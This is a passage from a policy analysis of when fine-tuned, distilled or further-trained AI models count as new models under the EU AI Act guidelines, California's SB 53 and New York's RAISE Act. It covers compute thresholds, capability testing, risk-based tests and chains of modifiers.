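The formula can also overstate the effect of further training. The scaling law applies when developers enlarge the model and the dataset together, but a modifier usually keeps the number of parameters fixed and can only add data. If the original developer had already trained the model on a lot of text for its size, a third more training may achieve less than the 4 percent in the table.

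### How much small amounts of post-training add

The claim that small shares change little is the weakest part of the argument. The broadest evidence against it comes from 2023 estimates by Davidson and colleagues, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes in detail. Davidson and colleagues looked at techniques that improve a finished model and estimated each one's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how much more training compute would have produced the same rise in benchmark scores. The gain was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for many. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

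A fivefold increase in training compute means adding four times the original amount. If fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute improves the model as much, each fine-tuning operation has the same effect as 400 pre-training operations. By comparison, a modification that just meets the one-third criterion raises total compute to only 1.33 times the original.

These figures measure only gains on benchmarks, often ones close to what the technique was meant to improve, and they predate today's reasoning models. The techniques also include better prompts and scaffolding (software that breaks a task into steps and passes them to the model), neither of which requires training. They improve what a product can do, but most lawyers would say the underlying model has stayed the same.

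For fine-tuning alone, Pistillo and Villalobos compared the test scores of three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, with those of their base models. Developers had fine-tuned the first two to follow instructions and the third on mathematics. Fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the original training compute in every case, which is below Pistillo and Villalobos's own threshold and far below the Commission's. They still conclude that it can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite a report that a training method called UL2R drastically improved a language model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute.

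They defend their line by arguing that fine-tuning usually brings out or adjusts abilities the base model already has, and seldom creates new general ones. That distinction helps somewhat in deciding who should answer for a model. If the original developer has fine-tuned the model in its own tests and found the hidden ability, its risk assessment already covers what a modifier might bring out. Otherwise, the distinction matters much less, because the modification lets people use an ability they could not use before.

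Reasoning models strengthen the case against using computing power to judge whether a modification matters. In Epoch AI's example of a tenfold cut in pre-training, post-training cost a tenth as much as the remaining pre-training. Suppose a separate company did that post-training on somebody else's base model. If cost is roughly proportional to computing operations, the company would have used 10 percent as many operations as the base model's pre-training. That would put it below both thresholds, even though it made the model perform like one with ten times the pre-training.

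Light fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. This can make the model much more dangerous without making it more capable, so even a perfect measure of capability would not detect the change.

### The case for keeping the line high

A regulator could lower the line to, say, half a percent, but would then have far too many modifications to supervise. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fine-tuning through hosted services is also common. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

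Most of these modifications are probably harmless. Williams and colleagues looked for verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm and found surprisingly few, although they add that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson explains the one-third criterion by saying that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that those making only small changes should not be "unduly burdened" with all the duties.

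No compute threshold, however low, will separate harmless modifications from dangerous ones, because a company that teaches a model its house style may use the same number of operations as one that teaches it to help with weapons. This is a good reason not to use a low threshold. A few small modifications do matter, though, and a regulator needs some other way to find them.

### Testing the model before and after

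The most direct alternative is to measure the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two measures.

One compares capability profiles, which rate a model's ability in several broad domains, such as logical reasoning. In a companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) produce these ratings using test questions labelled by how demanding they are. The regulator would rate the original and modified models in four domains, add up the four differences, and treat the modified model as new if the sum exceeded a set limit.

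How the regulator combines the differences affects which modification counts as larger. Suppose one modification raises one of the four ratings by 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, while another raises all four by 0.4. Adding the differences gives 0.8 and 1.6, so the second modification counts as larger. Taking only the largest difference gives 0.8 and 0.4, so the first does. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes changes to every rating, and because successive changes in the same direction add up.

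Their other measure compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a score called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probability agreement":

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree on multiple-choice questions, weighted by the probability each model gives each option. c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If the models agree 85 percent of the time and unrelated ones would agree 60 percent of the time, κ is 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.63. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The regulator would treat the modified model as new if the score fell below a limit.

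CAPA is better at detecting when a modified model gets different questions right but keeps the same profile. The profile is better at detecting when the model has improved greatly on the hardest questions and answers the rest as before. CAPA's results also depend heavily on which questions are chosen. This is useful for examining one dangerous subject, but a company that helps choose the questions could make its modification look small.

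Testing has three main drawbacks. First, Pacchiardi and colleagues expect it to be "moderately burdensome", though regulators could reuse tests that had already established whether the model was general-purpose. Second, results arrive only after training, whereas a company can estimate its compute in advance and notify the Commission in time. Third, ability tests reveal little about a model's inclinations. A modification could stop a model from refusing dangerous requests without changing its capability profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of these inclinations but leave the details for later work.

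The study also suggests a way to check whether compute is a good substitute for testing. Researchers would choose one method of modification, apply it to several models in varying amounts, and measure how much each model's profile changed. If compute, cost or the amount of data predicted the change well, a regulator could derive a threshold from the results. The study does not carry out this procedure, and it proposes no threshold for any of its measures because it treats that choice as a policy decision. It predicts that different methods would need different thresholds, because some fine-tuning methods are more efficient than others and removing an ability is much easier than adding one.

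The Joint Research Centre (2025) says that its series of studies, including this one, informed the Commission's guidelines. The Commission nevertheless adopted a single share for every method. Another study in the series, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommends regular reviews of compute thresholds. The proposed experiments would provide evidence for such a review of the one-third criterion.

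### Asking what the modification puts at risk

Williams and colleagues would base a modifier's duties on risk. They propose three questions:

- Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
- Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
- Did the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risks? If so, it also has duties.

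Reasons of the last kind include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, and a large amount of compute. For compute, they suggest starting at perhaps 10 percent of the threshold that brings original developers under the law, which would be 10^24 FLOP under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 170 times higher. But exceeding the lower figure would be only one sign of risk and would have milder consequences. The modifier would have to register with the authority and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective precautions.

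Under this test, the company that spent an afternoon making a frontier model friendlier would have no duties, while the one that spent an afternoon stopping a model from refusing to help with weapons would have them, because it knowingly removed a safeguard. The test is harder to apply to a company that weakened safeguards by accident. That company would have duties only if it had some reason to suspect the result, and it might have no such reason if it tested nothing.

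The proposal begins with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers to consider how others might modify their models. For example, a developer that hosts its own model could refuse fine-tuning jobs above 10 percent of the original compute or run extra checks on them. This approach would cost regulators little because they would deal with a few large companies, but it hardly works for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see or stop what others do with them. Direct duties on modifiers would follow if harm from modified models continued. Those duties would cost more because regulators would have more companies to supervise. Small modifiers may also know too little about the base model to judge its risks.

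Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third criterion and add a risk assessment, because even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They were discussing the Commission's draft guidelines, but their objection applies equally to the final ones. They considered requiring every modifier to prove through thorough testing that the risks had not grown, but concluded that this would burden companies without the necessary expertise. Instead, each modifier would do a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong, based on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third line or if the scan revealed major risks.

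In their examples, a company that fine-tunes a model on carefully selected industrial data would normally have no provider's duties. A company that uses news reports about named people might have them, because the model could start falsely accusing people of crimes. The heavier duties for systemic risk would apply only if the new danger was systemic.

A scan costs far less than testing, but it depends on the modifier foreseeing the risks. Hacker and Holweg reject a threshold based only on compute because small changes can have unexpected effects, and a modifier is unlikely to list such effects in a scan. The method should work well when the danger is evident from the data, as with hate speech or pathogen research, and less well when harmless-looking data has a surprising effect. The Commission could adopt part of the method without a new law, since its general test already depends on whether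 a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk.

The table shows how these tests apply to four modifications of a model that already poses systemic risk. It uses the 15 percent line as a test of who becomes a provider.

| Modification | One-third criterion | 15% line | Capability profile | Williams and colleagues | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hours of training for a friendlier tone | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
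| A few hours of training to remove refusals | No duties | No duties | Probably no duties | Duties | Duties |
| Reinforcement learning with 10% of the original compute, which greatly improves programming | No duties | No duties | Duties if the gain is broad enough | Duties if the modifier has reason to expect unacceptable risk | Duties if the scan finds major risks |
| Further training with 50% of the original compute, which changes little | Duties | Duties | No duties | Perhaps, because of the compute used | Duties, unless extensive evidence shows they are unnecessary |

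### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, which avoids having to decide which modifications are significant. In their illustrative wording, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially. The law would treat the result the same way whether the company called it a new model, a modified one or a new product built around an old one.

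Such a rule is easy to apply, since a company's spending is simpler to establish than its training compute and changes less from one model to the next. Companies might try to evade the rule by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

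They take more seriously the objection that the rule would cover too little. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones, small companies could cause great harm while spending far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer for those models, though they think the largest developers would still need their own rules.

This is a large gap for modified models. A start-up that removes the safeguards from a downloaded model would be outside the law. Two companies that each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 might both be outside it too, since each contribution costs only about $42 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

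Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a hybrid, in which the law would apply to any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations and would regulate all of that company's risky activities. This would bring in some companies with smaller budgets. But lawmakers would again have to specify whether a company that modifies another company's model has "trained" it with all the operations used to train it or only with those it added itself.

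## When the original developer's update counts as a new model

The one-third criterion applies only when a company modifies somebody else's model. When a developer keeps training its own model, the EU does not count the result as a new model, however much compute the developer adds. California and New York require the developer to publish another report once it has "substantially modified" the model, and largely let the developer decide what that means.

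### One pre-training run, one model

Developers distil models, merge their weights and quantise them, which means storing the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Because these steps overlap, the European Commission concluded that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and everything that the provider, or a contractor acting on its behalf, does downstream of that run as part of the same model, both before and after release.

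A version that the original developer builds from its earlier model counts as the same model, however much it has changed. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and later another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning still has one model, even though three quarters of the compute came later. An outside company doing the same reinforcement learning would have become the provider of the modified model after about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

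Product names don't matter either. In a disclosure about its training data, xAI (2025) gives September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1. If all four came from one large pre-training run, they would be a single model in the Commission's sense. The shared date doesn't prove that they did, since a company can start several runs in the same month. Unless a developer reveals which run each version came from, outsiders can only guess how many models the developer has.

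Under the broad view, the provider has less paperwork because it keeps only one set of documentation, but it must update that documentation and apply its copyright policy for as long as the model is in use. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks continuously. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, which would presumably include releasing a major update.

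The broad view could also postpone some duties. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, and the AI Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available. If an update is not a new model, a version released in 2026 may legally count as having been on the market before that date. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4 Fast that September, so if they share a pre-training run, both might get the extra time. The Commission could well resist this argument, since it would reward developers for reusing an old run.

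### A total that can pass the threshold after release

A provider must estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must still monitor the model's actual and expected compute throughout its lifecycle.

For example, a developer might release a model after using 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 10^24 on reinforcement learning, a total of 8 × 10^24. Eight months later, it decides to use another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The usual two-week deadline for notifying the Commission runs from that decision. The developer is clearly responsible, whereas responsibility can be unclear when an outside company takes a model over the threshold.

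An open-source model that crosses the threshold also loses any exemption from the documentation duties, because models with systemic risk don't qualify for it. Under the lifecycle rule, the earlier version released at 8 × 10^24 is the same model as the one at 1.1 × 10^25, so the duties for systemic risk seem to extend to it as well. This is a problem if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, because the developer can't add safeguards to their copies.

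It is also unclear how to count versions that branch off from the same base model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes a coding version and a medical version, using 2.5 × 10^24 on each. Each version alone took 8.5 × 10^24, but if both count as the same model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission's explanation of the lifecycle doesn't address this. Counting each version separately fits the general rule better, since the medical training contributed nothing to the coding version's capabilities.

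An update that adds little compute can still require a new notification if it improves the model's capabilities. If the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. For example, a provider that had relied on modest benchmark scores would have to do so after an update that raised them sharply.

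### Smaller versions and second pre-training runs

Developers often sell a small, cheap version of their best model alongside the full one. Whether the small version counts as a separate model in the EU seems to depend on how the developer made it. If the developer removed parts of the large model and retrained the rest on the large model's outputs, the small model's weights come from the original pre-training run, so it belongs to the same lifecycle.

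Another method is to train a small model from scratch on text generated by the large one. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, which suggests that the small model might also belong to the large one's lifecycle. But the Commission also describes a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities using a large amount of data. A small model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens has had its own run of this kind.

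A provider's systemic-risk duties for a small model trained on a large model's output can depend on whether the small model counts as new. For example, the large model might have a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and 100 billion active parameters. Generating 5 trillion tokens with it takes about 10^24 FLOP, and training a 20-billion-parameter model on them takes another 6 × 10^23. If the small model is new, its cumulative total is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, because the compute used to train the large model does not count. If it is part of the large model's lifecycle, it shares the large model's status, and its provider must include it in the risk assessment.

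A second large pre-training run produces a new model if the developer starts again from random parameters, even if the model keeps the old name. If the developer continues from the existing weights, the second run is downstream of the first, and under the Commission's wording the model stays the same. This holds even if the first run took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the second took 8 × 10^25. One could object that the second run contributed most to the model's general capabilities and should be called foundational. The total counted toward the threshold would still be 10^26 FLOP, because a developer that reuses weights has to count the compute that produced them. However, whether the result is a new model does affect whether the provider updates its existing documentation or has to prepare a new set.

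### What triggers a fresh risk assessment in the EU

Since an update is not a new model, providers need another way to tell when to repeat the risk assessment. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out measures providers can adopt to show they comply with the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how it follows the chapter, in a document that also serves as its framework under California's law. xAI issued a new framework in June that draws on the same chapter.

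In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to complete a risk assessment and then update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

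None of these triggers depends on the amount of compute, so an afternoon of fine-tuning that disabled the model's refusals would probably require a fresh assessment, while a long training run that achieved little would not. This avoids the main weakness of the one-third criterion for changes by the original developer, but it relies on the developer to notice their effects. OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed, but it does not commit to testing every update.

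The xAI (2026) framework, which took effect on June 30, lists very similar triggers: an updated model, a serious incident, riskier uses, or a material change in the basis for accepting the risks. However, these lead only to "smaller-scale" evaluations, which xAI again says it "may" conduct. It does commit to fully assessing its frontier models at least once a year.

An appendix to the Code, which OpenAI cites, also makes allowance for models that are "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI won't consider a six-monthly update necessary for such a model. It also won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

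The obvious way to judge whether a derived model is "similarly safe or safer" is to compare it with its parent. A small version that is weaker than an assessed model on every dangerous task, and has the same safeguards, would be a strong candidate for meeting that standard. But distillation can pass on abilities without passing on all the safeguards. A small version that explains how to grow a pathogen when the large one would have refused is not safer just because it is less capable overall. A developer therefore needs to test the small version's refusals as well as its abilities before relying on the comparison.

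### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

State law requires developers to decide whether an update is a substantial modification, but not whether it is a new model. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and the report must cover the same things in both cases. Neither SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act defines "substantially modified version" or gives a figure for how much change is substantial.

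Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A developer that uses a heavily modified model only inside the company therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. If the developer is large, its regular summaries to the state may still cover the risks.

The compute count by itself can require a report only once, when the model's total crosses the threshold. If a developer trains its own model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26. The developer then presumably has to report on it as a new frontier model, even if users notice little difference. Any later training adds to a total that is already over the threshold.

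The report's required contents help clarify what "substantially" means. Every frontier developer must list the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. If an update makes an important part of the last report wrong, there is a good case for calling it substantial. Teaching a model to speak would change the list of output types, and making it much better at virology could change the risk assessment, but giving it a friendlier tone would normally change neither.

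A small model made by removing most of a frontier model's parameters is harder to classify. The original training run arguably counts toward its training-compute total, which would make it a frontier model, and cutting that many parameters is a drastic modification. If a developer instead trains a small model from scratch on the frontier model's outputs, its total may be far below 10^26, and the developer could argue that it is a separate model outside the law rather than a "version" of the frontier model.

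Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they determine when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. New York requires them to explain this "in detail". Smaller frontier developers have to publish the same basic reports but don't need a framework, so they can judge updates case by case. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to define "substantial modification" in internal policy, with reference to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. An internal definition would not be enough for a large developer, which must publish its approach.

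### How the large developers approach the question

OpenAI comes close to giving a test for when a model is "substantially modified", but never states one. It treats the model reports required by the EU's Code as its transparency reports for California, but promises to update them only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". A reader can infer that OpenAI would publish a new California report after a material change in capabilities, but its framework does not commit it to doing so. OpenAI also publishes safety results when a model "launches", which leaves open whether a given update counts as a launch.

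OpenAI's EU test is also narrower than California's phrase. The test depends on whether the risks are still acceptable, so an update that added speech without adding danger would not meet it. That update could still be a substantial modification under the reading of California's phrase that the contents of the transparency report suggest.

xAI's current framework has no test for substantial modification either. In the December 2025 version, which it described as complying with SB 53, xAI said only that it "may" share benchmark results "upon new major releases", and it did not define a major release. That version did set numerical conditions for deployment. For example, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Such a condition can show that an updated model is too dangerous to release, but a model can change a great deal while staying on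 the right side of it. The 2026 version describes how xAI decides whether risks are acceptable without repeating those figures.

Google DeepMind bases its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to threat scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Both approaches could support a test based on what the updated model can do, in which an update would matter if it took the model to a new level or made a threat scenario more achievable. Such a test works well for choosing safeguards, but like OpenAI's EU test, it would overlook changes to a model's languages or uses.

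Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. It says the framework uses a tiered system to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but its announcement does not explain which updates call for a new report. Anthropic also proposes there a federal law under which developers would update their published documentation when models are "substantially modified". It does not define that phrase, so Congress would face the same problem of definition as California.

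These gaps fit a broader criticism in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026). It noted that all five companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

The table applies the rules to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and already on the market. The last column uses the reading based on the contents of the transparency report, and a court might not adopt that reading.

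| Change by the original developer | New model in the EU? | Fresh assessment under OpenAI's EU test? | New report in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hours of training for a friendlier tone | No | No | No |
| Speech output, with no added danger | No | No | Probably |
| Reinforcement learning with 1% of the original compute, which greatly improves virology | No | Yes | Yes |
| Further training with 50% of the original compute, which changes little | No | No | Probably not |
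| A second pre-training run that continues from the same weights and greatly improves the model | No | Yes, if it changes the risks | Yes |
| A new run of the same size from scratch | Yes | Yes, as a new model | Yes |

A developer has little reason to publish a more exact test. Both state laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. A company that promised a new report after any "material" change could dispute whether almost any update qualified, but if it had set the threshold at 5 percent of the original compute, skipping the report after a 6 percent update would break its promise.

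Developers can also change their tests. Under both laws, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Companies often revise such documents. Anthropic issued five new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a separate voluntary policy, between February and July 2026. A regulator checking whether a developer should have reported on an update would first have to establish which version of the framework applied on the day of release.

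## Repeated modifications and chains of developers

A company that modifies a model usually does so more than once, and other companies may build on the result. A regulator applying a compute threshold therefore has to decide whether to add up the compute used in one company's successive changes, whether to include changes by other companies, and whether to compare each change with the first model in the chain or with the latest.

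The one-third criterion in the European Commission's guidelines compares the compute for "the modification" with that of "the original model", but the guidelines don't explain what either phrase means for a model that has been modified several times. Orrick notes that they leave open whether modifications that are each below one third but together reach it meet the criterion, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they do.

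### What the Commission's words could mean

"The modification" could mean a single training run or everything a company has done to the model. The singular is only weak evidence for the first reading. The AI Office's consultation draft counted the resources "used to modify the model", which more naturally covers every step, and nothing in the final guidelines suggests the Commission changed the wording to narrow it.

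"The original model" could mean the first model in the chain or the one the modifier received. The European Commission wrote the passage with an "original provider" and one downstream modifier in mind. If that modifier makes a single change, both readings refer to the same model.

The choice matters because the cumulative total includes the compute used to train reused weights, so it grows with each modification. A modification's compute can therefore be large compared with the first model's total but small compared with the latest model's.

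A third possibility is to start from the last model that had a provider to assess it and count every change made since then, whoever made it. This reflects the Commission's concern that the original provider can't foresee the effects of a large modification. It fits the purpose of the rule well, but it stretches "the modification" to include other companies' work.

### One company, five steps

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company then modifies it in five successive steps of 10^25 FLOP each, releasing a new version every time. Each step is 20 percent of the laboratory's compute. As a share of all the compute used before it, each step is smaller than the last, falling from 20 percent to 16.7, 14.3, 12.5 and 11.1 percent. No step exceeds a third, whether the regulator compares it with the original model or the most recent version. Together, though, the five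 steps use as much compute as the laboratory's training run and bring the total to 10^26 FLOP.

If the company's steps add up, it reaches 40 percent with the second one and becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties. Adding them up is the better reading, because a training run is itself a long series of small updates. If each release started a new count, the result would depend on how often the company paused to publish. None of Cursor's frequent Composer releases could come near a third of the base model's compute on its own, even though Cursor did most of the training.

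Researchers who trace how models develop face the same problem. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives the example of someone who uploads a fine-tuned model and later fine-tunes it again. The study merges consecutive fine-tunings into one step because it covers only changes of method.

Compute from successive modifications should add up only along a single line of descent, as with versions that an original developer branches off from one base. If the company makes five separate versions, each directly from the laboratory's model, each version contains only 20 percent of added compute.

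A rule that adds up steps must also address how to count steps spread over time. A company that trains the same model every month with 2 percent of the base model's compute would cross the line in the seventeenth month, after a change no bigger than any of the previous sixteen. Any threshold on a running total may look arbitrary in this way, including the 10^25 threshold.

### Eight companies in a row

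Now suppose that each step is by a different company, and that each company adds just under a third of the total so far. Every step multiplies the total by almost 4/3:

C₈ ≈ C₀ × (4/3)^8 ≈ 10 × C₀

If the laboratory trained the first model with C₀ = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total after eight steps, C₈, is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission compares the compute used in each step with the training compute of the model that company received, none of the eight companies is a provider.

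The eighth company alone adds about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what the laboratory used. If each addition were compared with the compute used for the laboratory's model, the additions would be 33, 44, 59 percent and so on, and the second company would already exceed one third. That company would become the provider of its model, and the next comparison would start from that model. The third company would again be just below a third and the fourth would be above it, so every second company would become a provider.

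The table shows the result of each possible rule. "Last provider's model" means the most recent model in the chain that has its own provider. At the start, this is the laboratory's model.

| Rule | One company, five steps of 20% | Five companies, 20% each | Eight companies, each just under a third of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alone, compared with the model received | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
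| Each step alone, compared with the last provider's model | Nobody | Nobody | Second, fourth, sixth and eighth |
| Each company's own steps added, compared with the model it received | The company, at its second step | Nobody | Nobody |
| Everyone's steps added, compared with the last provider's model | The company, at its second step | Second and fifth | Second, fourth, sixth and eighth |

Only the last rule catches all three cases, but it can be unfair. When five companies each add 20 percent, the second and fifth have all the duties and the others have none, although all five did the same amount of work.

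With a chain of developers, the gap just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold also no longer stops at about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. If the first model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the same eight steps follow, the sixth company takes the total past 10^25 and the eighth brings it to 2 × 10^25. Further steps could raise it more, limited only by what developers were willing to spend.

Eight companies are unlikely to do this. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chain that starts at 2 × 10^25 would cost the first modifier about $5 million and the eighth about $35 million. Each company except the last would also have to let a potential competitor build on its work. Chains of two or three large steps are easier to imagine. For example, one company might adapt an open model to a group of languages, and another might then train that model to write software. Two steps of just under a third add about 78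 percent to the first model's compute.

### Whether the general test would catch these cases

Because the one-third criterion is only a sign of a "significant change", the Commission could treat a company as a provider even if no single modification met it.

That would probably work against the company that takes five steps. Under the scaling law Pistillo and Villalobos used, increasing compute by 20 percent lowers a model's loss by 2.7 percent, while doubling it lowers the loss by 9.9 percent. The company would have to argue that it never changed the model significantly, even though its latest version differs from the laboratory's by far more than the criterion requires.

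The test is harder to apply to the eight companies. The same formula predicts a fall of about 4 percent for each step and 29 percent for all eight. Each company could truthfully say that its own change was smaller than the one the Commission uses as its sign of significance. The Commission could answer that the eighth model is very different from the first, but it would then be holding the eighth company responsible for changes the other seven had made.

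A regulator that tests models must still choose which earlier model to compare them with. Pacchiardi and colleagues would add up the differences between two models' ability ratings. If the limit were 1.0 and each modification changed the ratings by a total of 0.2 in the same direction, no model would count as new compared with the one before it, but the sixth would count as new compared with the first. Testing does have the advantage that a regulator with the first and last models can measure the whole change without knowing who did what in between.

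Another approach sorts modifications by kind. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg class minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial. A company would then gain nothing by splitting up its reinforcement learning, because each part would be substantial. But minor fine-tunings would never add up to a substantial modification, however many there were.

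### Every step counts in the state laws, but against whom?

California and New York are clearer about adding up steps. California counts the original run and "any subsequent" fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then modifies it five times, using 10^25 each time, it has a frontier model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, regardless of how it divides the work. It could argue only that some steps were too small to be "material", which is a weak argument if it planned them together.

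Both laws are less clear when different companies carry out the steps, because they count modifications that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and companies B and C then modify it in turn, each using another 3 × 10^25. If "the developer" means whoever carried out each step, the last model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. If it means only C, the total leaves out B's modification and comes to 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A court would probably prefer the full total, since it would be strange to leave out only the middle step, though the drafters seem to have pictured only one modifier.

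Even if the full total counts, the duties fall on a person who "has used" or "intends to use" enough computing power. On the own-compute reading, a company's steps on the same model add up, but other companies' steps don't count toward its total. In the chain of eight that starts at 2 × 10^25 operations, the sixth company takes the model past 10^26. No company in the chain has used more than about 5 × 10^25, so on this reading the model has no frontier developer. On the inherited-compute reading, the sixth, seventh and eighth companies are all frontier developers. On the own-compute reading, two companies can take a model to 2 × 10^26 operations without either becoming a frontier developer, and each further company can add another 10^26.

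### Companies that split the work on purpose

According to Williams and colleagues, one weakness of any compute threshold for modifications is that developers can stop just below it. A group of companies that divides the work can stop below the threshold under one company's name and continue under another's.

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act gives a partial answer. Its definition of "person" includes individuals, companies, partnerships, joint ventures and a "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies agree to build a model together and each contributes 6 × 10^25 operations, the state can treat them as one person that has used 1.2 × 10^26. The pair is then a frontier developer even if only a developer's own compute counts.

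The act doesn't define "acting in concert". The words suggest a shared plan, so they should cover a joint project or two subsidiaries following one training schedule. They would be a poor fit for eight strangers who download one another's weights. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as when a laboratory publishes an unfinished model knowing that a particular partner will complete it. The act also doesn't specify which member of a group must publish the transparency report, or whether the state should combine the members' revenue for the $500 million test. If the group counts as a single person, it seems to follow that their revenue should be combined.

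SB 53 doesn't define "person", so a California court would have to rely on the state's general law and the word's ordinary meaning. Nothing in the act treats cooperating companies as one person. Its definition of "affiliate" treats even parent companies and their subsidiaries as separate persons, since it describes an affiliate as "a person" that controls another person, is under its control, or shares an owner with it. The act expressly combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't mention their computing power, and the revenue test applies only to someone who is already a frontier developer. If two subsidiaries each stay below 10^26 on the own-compute reading, their parent's revenue is therefore irrelevant.

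New York's act has the same definition of "affiliate", but the state's attorney general could use the words about acting in concert to argue that the subsidiaries were one person. A California official would have to rely on the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, or show that the parent was actually using the computers.

The EU has a rule with a similar effect. A company that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market is the provider, so it can't avoid that status by hiring five contractors to do 20 percent each. When a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it, the Commission usually considers the coordinator the provider, though it may sometimes be the consortium itself. The rules in both the EU and New York therefore cover companies that cooperate much better than companies that modify a model one after another without cooperating.

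### How much anyone knows about a model's ancestors

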